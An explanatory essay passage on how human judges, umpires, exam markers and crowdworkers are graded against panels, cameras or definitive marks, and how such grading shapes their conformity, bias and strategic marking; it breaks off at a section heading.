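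## Sports judges measured against a panel or a camera

X scores its volunteers against a verdict it computes from their own ratings, and has no outside record to test that verdict against. Figure skating is in a similar position, because no instrument measures how well somebody skated. In baseball, by contrast, the umpire judges where a pitch went, which a camera can record. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an imaginary box over home plate and a ball if it missed. The league can check that call against the camera's record, so it can grade an umpire without asking what other umpires saw.

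### Skating judges who stray from the panel

Unlike some exam scripts, a skating performance has no mark agreed beforehand, so officials assess the judges on a panel by comparing their marks for the same performance. A judge whose marks are often far from the rest of the panel's looks unreliable, even if she noticed something the others missed.

*Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* (Lee, 2008) used figure skating scores from the World Championships of 2001 to 2003 to test whether judges avoid giving marks that stand out, which the paper calls outlier aversion. This is hard to detect because honest judges also agree a lot. If a skater falls twice, every judge will mark her down, even if none of them is trying to match the others.

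Lee therefore followed individual judges from one skater to the next. After disagreeing with the panel about one skater, a judge who worries about her record has a reason to stay close to it on the next, because she has already used up some of the disagreement she is allowed, while a judge who disagreed honestly has no particular reason to, since the two performances are unrelated. According to a newspaper report quoted in the blog post *Study* (2008), Lee found that judges tried hardest to match their colleagues when they had differed widely from them on the previous skater.

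Judges may move toward the panel because they fear for their records, but they may also be trying to learn. A judge who sees that the panel gave a skater a much higher mark than she did may decide that she has been too strict and adjust, which would also bring her next mark closer to the others.

Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, an earlier version of the work, also tested this with a rule change around 2003, when skating began to hide which judge had given which mark and to count only the marks of some randomly drawn judges. If judges had agreed only because they saw the same skating, the spread of their marks shouldn't have depended on how they were assessed, but Lee reports in *Outlier Aversion in Evaluating Performance* that it did. This is better evidence that incentives affect judges' marks, although skating had just been through a judging scandal, which could have changed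 how judges behaved under any rules.

According to the 2004 version, outlier aversion removes at least 14% of the information in the marks. If that means information in the usual statistical sense, a panel of nine judges provides about as much as just under eight judges who ignored one another.

The loss probably affects some skaters more than others. A judge must submit her mark before she sees the other judges' marks, so to stay close to them she has to predict them from what everyone knew beforehand, such as each skater's reputation. In the passage quoted in the blog post, Lee says that judges rely on this "preperformance information" and give less weight to the competition itself. This is the same pull towards shared cues as in the worked case. It most harms a little-known skater who performs better than ever before, and according to the newspaper report, the best performers did suffer.

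Judges may rely on shared cues even when they aren't worried about their records. In a skating event with two stages, the skaters' order in the second stage depends on how they did in the first, so judges can infer something about the earlier results from the order. In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off, who should otherwise be much alike. Judges relied on the earlier scores, although they were instructed not to. This made the rankings worse, particularly when the order was only a rough guide to how the skaters had done. If all the judges on a panel do this, the panel will look reliable on any measure of agreement.

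Researchers who try to catch biased judges face the same problem as the officials. Cosmos' *Judging the sports judges* describes an analysis of eight sports, from diving to dressage, that measured each judge's error as the distance from the panel's median mark. In most of these sports, judges agreed more about the best performances than about middling ones. A judge who marks many middling performances will therefore have larger measured errors than an equally good colleague who marks finals. An assessor with enough data can correct for this, but still can't tell from the data whether the median was wrong.

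### Judges who see their colleagues' marks

In several sports, judges get open feedback, meaning they learn what scores their colleagues gave one competitor before they mark the next. *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment on whether this feedback makes the scores of judges on a panel converge.

A later gymnastics experiment separated the immediate effect of seeing colleagues' marks from the lasting effect. Twenty-three certified Flemish judges of women's gymnastics, in panels of up to five, marked videos of 30 vaults. During the first 15 vaults, some panels saw their colleagues' marks and others didn't. During the second 15, some panels from each group saw them and others didn't. In the first half, marks varied less within the panels that saw them. Marks within those panels also varied less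 in the second half, even if the judges could no longer see their colleagues' marks.

This persistence suggests that the judges were doing more than trying to fit in. A judge who adjusted her marks only for that reason should have gone back to her own standard once her colleagues' marks were hidden. It seems more likely that these judges were unsure how many points to deduct for a bent knee, took their colleagues' marks as guidance, and kept the standard they had picked up. Cheng and Gonzalez, in *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*, call the result a conformity bias, but in the terms used here it is closer to herding or learning, because the judges seem to have changed their minds.

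It is unclear whether the change was an improvement. Marks would vary less whether a panel converged on the correct deduction for a bent knee or on whatever its most confident member gave first. The experiment was also small. Twenty-three judges are enough for only four panels of five, and the researchers had four combinations of feedback to compare, so one persuasive judge could have noticeably affected the results.

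Cheng and Gonzalez also mention a study of synchronised swimming in which judges who knew their colleagues' marks tried to deviate less from the average later in the competition. In real competitions, this feedback both informs judges and reminds them how far they have strayed. The gymnastics experiment shows that the information alone can be enough.

In judo, the referee announces a score, and two judges of lower status must publicly correct it if they disagree. They are like a reviewer who sees the rater's label before giving his own. *Judges in judo conform to the referee because of the reactive feedback* describes an experiment that varied whether 20 certified Flemish judges knew the referee's score, and it found that knowing the score led them to conform. As in the worked case, a judge who goes along with the score he sees raises agreement without adding accuracy. The judges' scores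 might be more informative if they scored first and compared afterwards.

### Hiding who gave which mark

Hiding colleagues' marks from a judge changes what she knows when she gives her own mark, but she may still have to sign it. Skating adopted anonymity, which hides from the public which judge gave which mark. An anonymous judge can still see the panel's marks after each skater.

Figure skating made judges' marks anonymous after a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Two judges who agree to help each other's skaters need to check that the other kept the deal, and a national federation that pressures its judge needs to check that the judge complied. Anonymity makes these arrangements harder to enforce because nobody outside the sport's governing body can tell which judge gave which mark. But it also prevents journalists and rival teams from seeing who cheated.

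National federations probably put considerable pressure on skating judges. Before the reform, the federations chose the judges, and those who favoured their compatriots were more likely to judge at the Olympics. In ski jumping, where selection was centralised, biased judges were less likely to go. A skating judge was therefore assessed both by the sport's officials, who wanted her scores close to the panel's, and by her federation, which wanted her to help its skaters.

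The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested which effect of anonymity was stronger. After the reform, he could no longer see whether a particular judge had favoured her own country's skaters, but he still knew who was on the panel, so he compared how well skaters did with and without a compatriot among the judges. The difference includes the compatriot's own favouritism and any favours she obtained from colleagues. It grew slightly after the reform, so anonymity apparently didn't reduce favouritism and may have protected some of it.

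The reform combined several changes, including the random draw and later a new scoring system, so the small increase can't be attributed to anonymity alone. But an increase is still poor evidence for a measure meant to reduce favouritism. Skating abandoned anonymous judging in 2016.

Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest, seems to work better. Suppose four judges give a skater 5.2, 5.3, 5.3 and 5.4, and a fifth judge, from her own country, thinks she deserves 5.4. If the fifth judge gives 5.9 instead, the plain average rises by 0.1, but the trimmed average stays the same because the 5.9 is dropped. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 evaluations by experts from different countries and found that experts gave their compatriots significantly higher scores on panels without trimming. On panels with trimming, the favouritism was generally too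 small to distinguish from chance.

Trimming removes the benefit of an inflated mark without punishing the judge who gives it, so an honest judge who sees a performance differently needn't fear for her job. Her mark may still have no effect on the result, even if she is the only one who is right. A cheat can defeat trimming by recruiting a second judge, since the organisers discard only one of the two high marks.

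### Umpires in ballparks with cameras

In the 2000s, Major League Baseball used cameras in only some ballparks to track pitches and check umpires' calls. Umpires work in many parks, so researchers could compare how they called pitches with and without the cameras.

Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found in *Strike Three* that baseball umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity from their own, mainly where few people were scrutinising the umpires. The advantage to a pitcher of sharing the umpire's race, measured by the share of called pitches that were strikes, was over one percentage point smaller in parks with cameras than in parks without. This could mean that a one-point advantage vanished under the cameras, or that a smaller advantage became a small disadvantage.

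Umpires now make about 160 ball-or-strike calls per game, or 80 for each team's pitchers, so an effect of one percentage point comes to less than one call per team. It could still matter over a season. Parsons and colleagues also found that pitchers who expected bias threw more pitches that left the umpire little to decide, such as fastballs over the middle of the plate, which are easier to hit. A pitcher's statistics could therefore suffer even if the umpire called every pitch correctly, and a study of the calls alone would not show this.

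Other kinds of scrutiny besides cameras also seemed to reduce the bias. An early version of the study covered every pitch from 2004 to 2006, and the University of Texas at Austin (2007) reported that the bias shrank at well-attended games and when the batter had three balls or two strikes, so that the next call could end his turn. These comparisons don't depend on which parks had cameras, so they make it more plausible that umpires respond to being watched. Umpires may also concentrate harder when a call matters more.

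Other researchers have disputed the finding. Birnbaum (2010) examined the early version closely in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* and was unsure that the bias was widespread. Baseball Prospectus describes two later papers that studied the same question over more seasons, one by Tainsky, Mills and Winfree using data from 1997 to 2008, and one by Hamrick and Rasp using data from 1989 to 2010. Hamrick and Rasp found limited and sometimes contradictory evidence of bias, and no consistent effect of monitoring. A preprint, *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, discusses how the result can change with the data, the period, the statistical model and the way researchers classify players by race.

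Small effects in large datasets are often this fragile. It seems reasonable to believe that cameras can reduce an umpire's bias, but it is much less certain how much bias there was to reduce. The comparison of parks also assumes that, apart from the cameras, no difference between them affected pitchers of one race more than another.

### What happened when MLB narrowed the tolerance

MLB uses cameras to locate each pitch, but it still has to decide how large a miss counts against the umpire. For about two decades it allowed a margin of two inches, which it cut to three quarters of an inch for the 2025 season under a new labour agreement with the umpires. An MLB official confirmed the reduction, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes*. Umpires' grades can affect who works in the postseason and who keeps his job, according to OutKick's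 *Unbeknownst To Teams, MLB Quietly Changed The Strike Zone, With Massive Results*.

The strike zone in the rulebook stayed the same, and according to Sports Illustrated, the league didn't tell umpires to call a smaller one, but players noticed that the zone had shrunk. Travis d'Arnaud, a catcher for the Los Angeles Angels, said that every umpire had shrunk his zone. Umpires called fewer strikes at the edges, which upset both pitchers and catchers. Some catchers had become skilled at catching a pitch just outside the zone so that it looked like a strike.

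A narrower tolerance may have shrunk the zone, rather than just making umpires more careful in both directions, because of where the old margin lay, though accounts of that differ. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* says that the old margin covered two inches outside the zone and that the new one covers three quarters of an inch on either side of the edge. Under the old rule, an umpire made an error if he called a ball on a pitch just inside the zone, but not if he called a strike on a pitch an inch outside, so a strike was the safer call when he was unsure. He did best to call strikes until a pitch looked more than an inch outside, which was halfway across the margin. The halfway point of the new margin is the edge itself, so an umpire who wants good grades should pull his zone in by an inch on every side.

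CBS Sports and Sports Illustrated say instead that the old margin ran two inches both inside and outside the edge of the zone. If so, the safest place to switch from calling strikes to calling balls was the edge under both the old and new margins. But narrowing the margin made a strike call on a pitch just outside the zone much more likely to count as an error. Suppose an umpire's reading of a pitch is typically off by about an inch, and a pitch looks to him an inch outside. If he called it a strike, he had a 16% chance of an error on his record under the old margin and has a 60% chance under the new one. Calling it a ball carries a risk of at most 4% under either margin. Since the change in 2025, umpires who habitually called a slightly large zone have risked many more recorded errors if they continued.

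On either account, umpires moved towards the standard the league measured them against. This was presumably what MLB wanted, and it brought their calls closer to the written rule. Unlike Facebook's moderators, who had to guess what a QA thought about a post, an umpire can study and learn the measured edge of the strike zone.

It is harder to say how much more accurate the umpires became. FanGraphs puts their accuracy above 92% in 2021 and close to 93% in 2023. It then fell in 2024 for the first time. Accuracy had been rising for years under the old margin, and some rebound from a bad year was likely under any rule.

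The old margin also complicates the research on racial bias. If the league ignored misses of up to two inches when it graded umpires in the parks with cameras, an umpire could have favoured some pitchers on close pitches, where bias is easiest, without lowering his grade. Parsons and colleagues nevertheless found less bias in those parks. Perhaps umpires didn't know about the margin or didn't trust it, or perhaps being recorded affected them more than how their grades were calculated.

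### When players choose which calls to check

MLB had been using a camera tracking system to grade umpires after the fact, and in 2026 it began using the system to change calls during games. Under the Automated Ball-Strike System, or ABS, the umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, catcher or pitcher can challenge a call, and the tracking system's call then replaces the umpire's. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed, as CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* explains.

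Players made 10,557 challenges that season, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The overturn rate is higher than umpires' overall error rate because players challenge only calls they think are wrong. Early in the season, they challenged about one ball-or-strike call in 39. Over the full season, they averaged 4.35 challenges a game, and the system reversed between two and three calls a game, or about 1.5% of all ball-or-strike calls. If umpires still missed around 7% of calls, as the earlier accuracy figures suggest, they missed about 11 a game, and challenges corrected roughly a fifth of those.

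Facebook audited a random sample of Miguel's decisions, so his score was a noisy estimate of how he did on all of them. An umpire's overturn rate depends on who is challenging, so it doesn't give a similar estimate for all his calls. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Among catchers, J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81%, while Francisco Alvarez of the New York Mets won 47%. An umpire could call two games equally well and still have a higher overturn rate in the one where Realmuto was challenging. ESPN's *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker* (2026) nonetheless ranks umpires alongside batters, catchers and teams.

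MLB has tried to make sure that players rely on their own judgement when they challenge calls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the league delays its pitch-location data and that the box on television no longer marks each pitch as a ball or a strike. Otherwise, somebody watching a screen could signal to the batter which calls to dispute, and every challenge would succeed. Similarly, Community Notes counts a rating only if the rater gave it before the note had a status.

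Umpires could learn to predict who will challenge a call, as well as what the camera will show. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz batted 686 times in 2026 without challenging once, so an umpire who cared only about avoiding public reversals would give the close calls against him and be careful with Realmuto. That umpire would have the same reason to give close calls against a team that has lost both its challenges, because it can't dispute anything for the time being. No one seems to have shown that umpires do this. MLB's data would make it fairly easy to check, by comparing close calls against a team before and after it runs out of challenges. The league's routine grading gives umpires a reason not to try it, provided the grading still covers pitches nobody challenges.

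Dave Roberts, manager of the Los Angeles Dodgers, thinks the system has improved umpiring because "no one wants to be embarrassed". The catcher James McCann told NBC Sports that the strike zone seemed tighter and pointed out that umpires now get instant feedback. Cody Bellinger of the New York Yankees replied, in effect, that 20 to 25 games were too few to tell. If McCann is right, umpires are learning a standard from feedback, much as the Flemish gymnastics judges apparently did. But umpires' opinions can't change what the camera records, so a crew that shared a bad habit would still find out about it.

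Umpires find out only how their calls compare with the zone that MLB has chosen. Joe Martinez, a league vice president and former pitcher, told AARP that the strike zone was probably the hardest question the league faced in testing the system. MLB settled on a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, the width of home plate, that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches it. The league says players generally find this zone acceptable, and it is slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

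Umpires had usually judged the zone by the batter's stance. As the Inquirer explains, a batter who crouches now has a larger zone than he is used to, so an umpire who still judges by stance will call some pitches balls that the system counts as strikes. MLB set the top of the zone at 53.5% of the batter's height, which is about 38.5 inches above the ground for a batter six feet tall. If MLB had picked 55%, the top would be an inch higher, and an umpire who called strikes in that inch would be right.

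## Exam markers checked by second marking and seeded scripts

Exam boards can't define a good essay by measurement, as MLB defines a strike. In England, the boards have senior examiners mark some students' answers beforehand and compare other markers' marks with theirs. The exams are mainly GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, taken at about 18. According to the exams regulator, Ofqual (2025), students produced more than 17 million scripts in summer 2025 (a script is one student's answers to one paper), and examiners fulfilled around 73,000 marking contracts.

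### How seeds work

Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree on a mark for each. Exam boards call that mark "definitive" and the answer a "seed". *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a government guide, explains that boards then mix the seeds at random into the answers that examiners mark on screen. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, report that seeds usually make up about 5% of the answers, so an examiner who marks 400 answers will mark about 20 seeds. She doesn't know which they are and can't see the definitive mark. The student gets the definitive mark, whatever mark she gives.

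Boards allow the two marks to differ by up to a set amount, called the tolerance. It varies with the subject and the type of question, and it should reflect how far two equally skilled examiners can reasonably differ, according to Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015). If the definitive mark is 14 and the tolerance is two, any mark from 12 to 16 is acceptable. If an examiner marks outside the tolerance, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking.

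One or more senior examiners, often including the paper's principal examiner, usually set the definitive mark. Boards keep no formal record of who set each mark.

For long answers, some boards also use blind double marking, in which two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. One version treats both marks as acceptable and gives the student the higher one, unless the two are too far apart. In another, the second examiner is always a senior, whose mark is treated as correct and stands. In their 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead and colleagues analysed 16.4 million checks from summer 2017. Only about 198,000 of them came from double marking, and the rest came from seeds.

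Seeds can make examiners look more consistent than they are. Examiners sometimes learn a seed's definitive mark after marking it, and may remember that mark if they get the same seed again. On some systems, the people who set the definitive marks may later mark the same seeds themselves.

### How often markers agree with the senior examiner

In the 2015 data, physics examiners gave the definitive mark on 94.7% of about 2.2 million seeds. Their misses were balanced, with about 60,000 marks too low and 57,000 too high. In English, examiners gave the definitive mark on about half of questions, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. The difference is partly because many physics questions carry only one or two marks, so few wrong marks are possible.

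Students care more about grades than marks, so Rhead and colleagues estimated how often markers' differences would move a student across a grade boundary. Their 2018 figures imply these averages for a single exam paper:

| Subject | Chance of getting the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 86.1% |
| Physics | 80.5% |
| French | 74.1% |
| Psychology | 64.0% |
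| Geography | 60.2% |
| English language | 51.5% |
| English literature | 51.0% |
| History | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 44.6% |

A whole qualification usually combines several papers, and errors on one partly cancel errors on another. The chance of getting the definitive grade for the whole qualification ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature. For every qualification, the chance of getting that grade or one next to it was above 95%.

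In the Schools Week headline, a grade counts as correct only if it matches the senior examiner's. But an essay can have more than one reasonable mark, and the boards' systems store only one. Rhead and colleagues note that the figures would be higher if they could count every reasonable mark as a success. The figures also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are. A two-mark difference changes many more grades when the boundaries are four marks apart than when they are ten marks apart, even though the marking is equally good.

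Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published these figures by subject only once, in November 2018. Schools Week's more recent explainer, *Inside the exams factory*, still quotes them. In a May 2025 letter, Ofqual said its research showed that marking was generally good and comparable with other countries' systems.

In the newest statistics, students and schools challenged 4.6% of grades in 2025, down from 5.1% the year before, Tes reported. The drop doesn't show that marking improved. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) explains that boards accept requests only through schools. Most scripts sent for review have come from students just below a grade boundary, and a student whose mark was too low but still in the middle of a grade has little reason to ask.

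Publishing the consistency figures every year might weaken the checks. Rhead and colleagues warn that a board could easily improve its figures by removing the seeds that markers often get wrong. Those may be the seeds that reveal most about the marking.

### Second markers who can see the first mark

Researchers have known since the 1970s that two examiners agree more when the second can see what the first wrote. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, gave two senior examiners the same 200 scripts, half with the original marks and comments and half as clean copies. According to Ofqual's 2015 review of this research, the new marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 when the examiners could see the originals and 5.51 when they couldn't.

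Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, repeated the comparison with 200 GCSE scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each marked half the scripts as clean copies and the other half with the original marks and comments showing. The second examiner had the halves reversed, so every script was re-marked once clean and once with the original marks and comments. Two assistant examiners also marked clean copies.

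| | Greek (out of 60) | English (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from original, assistants, marks hidden | 2.16 | 4.49 |
| Average difference from original, seniors, marks hidden | 1.97 | 5.64 |
| Average difference from original, seniors, marks visible | 0.67 | 1.84 |

The English seniors were more generous than the original markers, giving an average of 25.3 when they couldn't see the original marks, which averaged 22.1. When they could see them, they gave 22.7. The same two people marked the same 200 scripts in both conditions, so seeing the original marks seems to have removed about four fifths of the difference between their standard and the original one.

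It's unclear whether this made their marks better. The assistants, working from clean copies, gave an average of 21.5, close to the original. Perhaps the seniors were too generous and seeing the marks corrected this, or perhaps they were right and deferred to marks that were too low. Vidal Rodeiro similarly says that the second examiner may be unable to ignore the first, or may see from the comments why the first mark was fair.

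The assistants hadn't seen anyone else's marks, so their marks offer a rough test of whether the seniors copied the original marks when they could see them. In English, the assistants' marks correlated at 0.70 with the original marks, 0.68 with the seniors' marks from clean copies and 0.74 with the seniors' marks when they could see the originals. If the seniors had only copied, the last correlation would have been about 0.70. It was slightly higher, which suggests that they combined the first examiner's judgement with their own. But the difference is small for 200 scripts, and correlation doesn't reflect how generous each examiner was.

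Other studies found that visible marks raise agreement. According to Ofqual's review, Billington compared two ways of monitoring examiners in 2012, and the method that left their marks visible to the senior examiner overestimated their accuracy. Fearnley tested double marking in English and business and found it slightly more reliable when the second examiner used clean scripts.

Ofqual then ran its own experiment to find out which method gives students the most accurate marks. Thirty-two senior examiners marked 280 scripts from three papers, all of which had already been reviewed in 2014. They reviewed some scripts with the original marks visible and marked others from clean copies. Ofqual also had pairs of examiners mark clean copies separately and then agree on a mark by phone. It estimated each script's "true score" by averaging all the marks examiners gave its clean copies.

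The pairs came closest, with 86% of their marks within two of the true score, compared with 74% of the original marks. Reviews with the original marks visible were second, about five or six percentage points behind the pairs. Single marks from clean copies were less accurate than either. This is surprising because Ofqual included those marks in the average it used as the true score, which should have given them an advantage.

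A likely explanation is that an examiner who works alone from a clean copy loses the first examiner's judgment and adds errors of her own, while one who sees the first mark can draw on both judgments. A board that wants the most accurate mark for a student may do well to show the reviewer the original mark, but if it wants to know how good the first examiner is, it should hide that mark. Ofqual's true score also can't show whether examiners share a bias, because it is an average of their marks. If they all overrate neat handwriting, the true score will be too high for neat scripts.

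### Do markers guess the senior examiner's mark?

A marking tolerance reduces the reward for guessing the senior examiner's mark. An examiner who is fairly sure her mark is within two marks of the definitive one gains little by predicting it exactly. She gains more from guessing when she is unsure, and the safest mark is then often nearer the middle of the range.

Suppose the definitive marks for a 20-mark essay average 12, with a standard deviation of 4. An examiner's readings differ from the definitive marks by an error with a standard deviation of 3, and she reads one essay as an 18. Some readings that high are overestimates, so her best forecast of the definitive mark is about 16. With a tolerance of two marks, she passes the check 53% of the time if she gives 18 and 70% if she gives 16. For the same reason, she is more likely to pass if she raises a 6 to an 8. Essays she reads as 18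 and 6 then end up eight marks apart instead of 12, which disadvantages the better student.

If the definitive marks are right, an examiner who wants only to give the correct mark should also allow for her own errors. Examiners whose marks cluster around the middle may therefore be predicting the senior examiner's marks, or they may just be allowing for their own mistakes.

Ofqual's experiment offers a little evidence on whether examiners in England think this way. Ofqual asked the examiners whether they had marked differently when they knew that small changes to the original mark would be ignored. Of the 31 who answered, 28 said no. One of the others said they were more likely to alter borderline decisions, because small increases would not reach the student. Another said they were less likely to change a mark that was close to their own. So a few examiners say they adjust to how others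 will use their marks. But the question was about reviewing, where no job depended on the answer, and people may not notice or admit that they are playing safe.

Vidal Rodeiro's data allow a rough check of whether monitoring pushes examiners towards middle marks. The original examiners were monitored live and those in the experiment weren't, so if monitoring has this effect, the original marks should have been more bunched. In English, they were slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 7.8 compared with 6.9 to 7.6 for the new marks. In Greek, there was almost no difference. This is weak evidence against a large effect, since different people did the marking and careless marking also spreads marks out.

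Two studies of American essay scorers provide agreement rates for comparison. In one, cited by Rhead and colleagues, scorers of the Test of Written English gave exactly the definitive mark on 65% to 75% of essays. The other, of essays scored at six levels, found exact agreement of 59% to 63%. Agreement rates like these can't show whether scorers read well, guessed what their supervisors would say or avoided extreme marks.

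Exam boards could use records they already have to test whether examiners play safe after missing a seed, much as Lee followed skating judges from one performance to the next. If these examiners' marks on ordinary essays then bunch together more than before, and more than the marks of colleagues who passed, the examiners are probably playing safe. The board would have to allow for retraining, which might rightly make a reckless examiner's marks less extreme.

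### The rule that protects a reasonable mark

After students get their results, their school can ask for a review, in which another examiner sees the original marks and comments. Ofqual found that reviewers often replaced a reasonable mark with a slightly different one. In 2014, over 80% of their changes were within the tolerance that boards allow in ordinary marking. A student just below a grade boundary could go up a grade with one extra mark and was very unlikely to go down a grade. Some teachers called asking for a review a "one way bet". Students whose schools didn't ask for a review, or couldn't pay for one, couldn't gain a grade this way.

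Ofqual considered having boards ignore any change within a fixed tolerance, but rejected the idea after its experiment. Ignoring changes of up to three marks left the results further from the true score than ignoring changes of up to two. Some small changes correct real mistakes, such as a point the first examiner missed.

In 2016, Ofqual told exam boards to change a mark only if there had been an error. Ofqual's *Decisions on changes to regulations for enquiries and appeals* (2016) counts three things as errors: an administrative mistake, a failure to apply the mark scheme where no academic judgement was involved, and "an unreasonable exercise of academic judgment". Under this rule, a reviewer who would have given an essay 16 must leave a 14 unchanged if a competent examiner could have given it, but she must still correct a one-mark mistake in adding up. Ofqual (2019) later said that boards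 should not replace one legitimate mark with another.

The rule requires the reviewer to see the original mark, because she has to decide whether it was reasonable. It also removes most of the examiner's reward for predicting the reviewer's verdict. If a board judged examiners by how often reviewers changed their marks, an examiner under the old practice would do well to guess the reviewer's 16 and award that instead of her own 14. Under the new rule, the 14 is no more likely to be changed than the 16. Guessing helps her only if the reviewer would find her honest mark unreasonable, and then the guess may bring her closer to the mark scheme.

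The reviewer's incentives change too. Ofqual's *Fairness at the heart of proposed changes to marking reviews and appeals* says boards must monitor reviewers for consistency. A reviewer who expects her supervisors to question changed marks more than unchanged ones has a reason to leave doubtful marks alone. Even before the rule, 17 of the 31 examiners in Ofqual's survey said they were mainly looking to confirm the original marks.

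Reviewers seem to consider how their decisions affect the student. On one paper in Ofqual's experiment, they lowered 38% of marks and raised 37%. In the earlier, real review of the same scripts, reviewers had lowered 23% and raised 41%. Ofqual suggests that reviewers may be reluctant to take marks from a real student, although the examiners in the experiment may also have become stricter in the months between the two reviews.

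It is hard to tell how much the rule changed what reviewers do. The share of grades that schools challenged fell from 6% to 4.8%, Schools Week reported, but that figure measures schools' requests rather than reviewers' decisions. Ofqual later said it was "especially disappointed" that boards hadn't done enough to end the old practices, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers' marking changes*.

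The rule also doesn't change how boards use seeds. During the marking season, a board still compares an examiner's mark on a seed with one definitive mark to decide whether she can continue. The tolerance gives her some of the same protection, but its width is fixed in advance, while the range of reasonable marks depends on the essay. Two examiners might reasonably differ by five marks on a strange but brilliant essay and by one on a dull one.

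### What a seeded essay tests

In mathematics, anyone who doubts a definitive mark can check it by working through the problem. Essay marks can't be checked this way, so a seeded essay tests whether the examiner applies the senior examiner's standard. This is worth testing because the board has authorized the senior examiner to interpret the mark scheme, and students need consistency as much as Facebook's users do.

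But the result can depend heavily on which senior examiner set the definitive mark. When Vidal Rodeiro's senior English examiners marked clean copies, they differed from the original mark by more than four out of 40 on 51.5% of scripts. If a board had used their marks as definitive, with a tolerance of four, the original examiners would have failed the check on about half the seeded scripts, but that wouldn't have shown that they marked badly. The seniors hadn't had the full training meeting that comes before live marking, so a real board would probably do better.

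Senior examiners can also make simple mistakes, such as overlooking a paragraph. Rhead and colleagues point out that if the examiners' most common mark for a seeded script differs from the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be wrong. This check is valuable because many examiners mark the same script without seeing one another's marks, but it works only if they report their own judgments. If they have all learned that the senior examiner likes long essays, they will agree with her about a long one, and the board will have no sign of a problem.

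A board could look for such a bias by taking a short essay and adding a page that earns no marks under the mark scheme. Some senior examiners would mark the short version and others the long one, without knowing about the change. If they gave the long version 16 and the short one 12, an examiner who correctly gave both a 12 would pass the check on the short essay and fail it on the long one.

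## Crowdworkers paid for agreeing with one another

An exam board has senior examiners who can set the mark for a seeded essay. A company that pays a few cents per label often has nobody who can set the right answer, so it may give each item to two workers and pay both if their answers match. Economists call this rule output agreement. It is the simplest kind of peer prediction, the family of payment rules that score raters against one another without known answers. A rater has no later reviewer whose tastes she could learn, so she has to guess what another rater will say while he is guessing about her.

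The ESP Game, an early online game, used output agreement to label pictures. It showed two players the same image and rewarded them for giving it the same label. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) explains that players could do well by typing very common labels, because a partner was likely to type them too. To counter this, the game had a list of "taboo words" that earned no points.

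### Honest answers and empty answers

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction with a Halloween story that makes the incentives easy to calculate. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, or type B, where 70% are M&M's. Without knowing the type, each child secretly gets one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays the children by comparing their claims. In the output agreement version of the game, a child earns $1.50 if her claim matches that of another child picked at random, and $0.10 if it doesn't.

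If a child gets an M&M, the house is probably type B, so there is a 59% chance that another child also got one. If the others are honest, she can expect 92 cents for telling the truth and 68 cents for claiming a gummy bear. A child who gets a gummy bear can expect $1.03 for telling the truth and 57 cents for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no child can expect to gain by being the only one to lie.

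But suppose all the other children say "gummy bear" whatever they got. A child with an M&M then earns 10 cents for the truth and $1.50 for saying "gummy bear" too. This is also an equilibrium, but the clown learns nothing about the house. The children also earn more this way, getting $1.50 every time compared with an average of 98 cents if they are all honest.

No payment rule based only on the raters' own reports can remove every equilibrium in which raters ignore what they know. As Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, a rater has no reason to base her report on what she knows if nobody else does.

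If the right answer is rare, a rater paid for agreement can expect to earn more by lying, even when all the other raters are honest. Faltings and colleagues give the example of looking for cats in pictures that seldom contain one. Suppose 5% of the pictures contain a cat, usually a small one. Raters spot it 60% of the time, and they report a cat in 1% of the pictures that don't have one. A rater who sees a cat can be about 76% sure it is there, but there is only a 46% chance that a second rater, who may miss it, will report it too. The first rater is therefore more likely to match the second by reporting no cat.

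Faltings and colleagues propose a rule for such cases, the Peer Truth Serum, which divides the bonus for a match by how common the answer usually is. About 4% of reports in the example say "cat", so a match on "cat" would pay about 24 times as much as a match on "no cat". A rater who sees a cat now does best to report it. A rater who doesn't see one still does best to say so, since the chance that someone else reports a cat is only about 2%. However, the rule makes it very tempting for raters to all say "cat" every time, because they would collect the large bonus on every picture. Faltings and colleagues acknowledge this but think workers would find it hard to coordinate unless there was a single very unlikely answer.

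### Experiments in which matching helped

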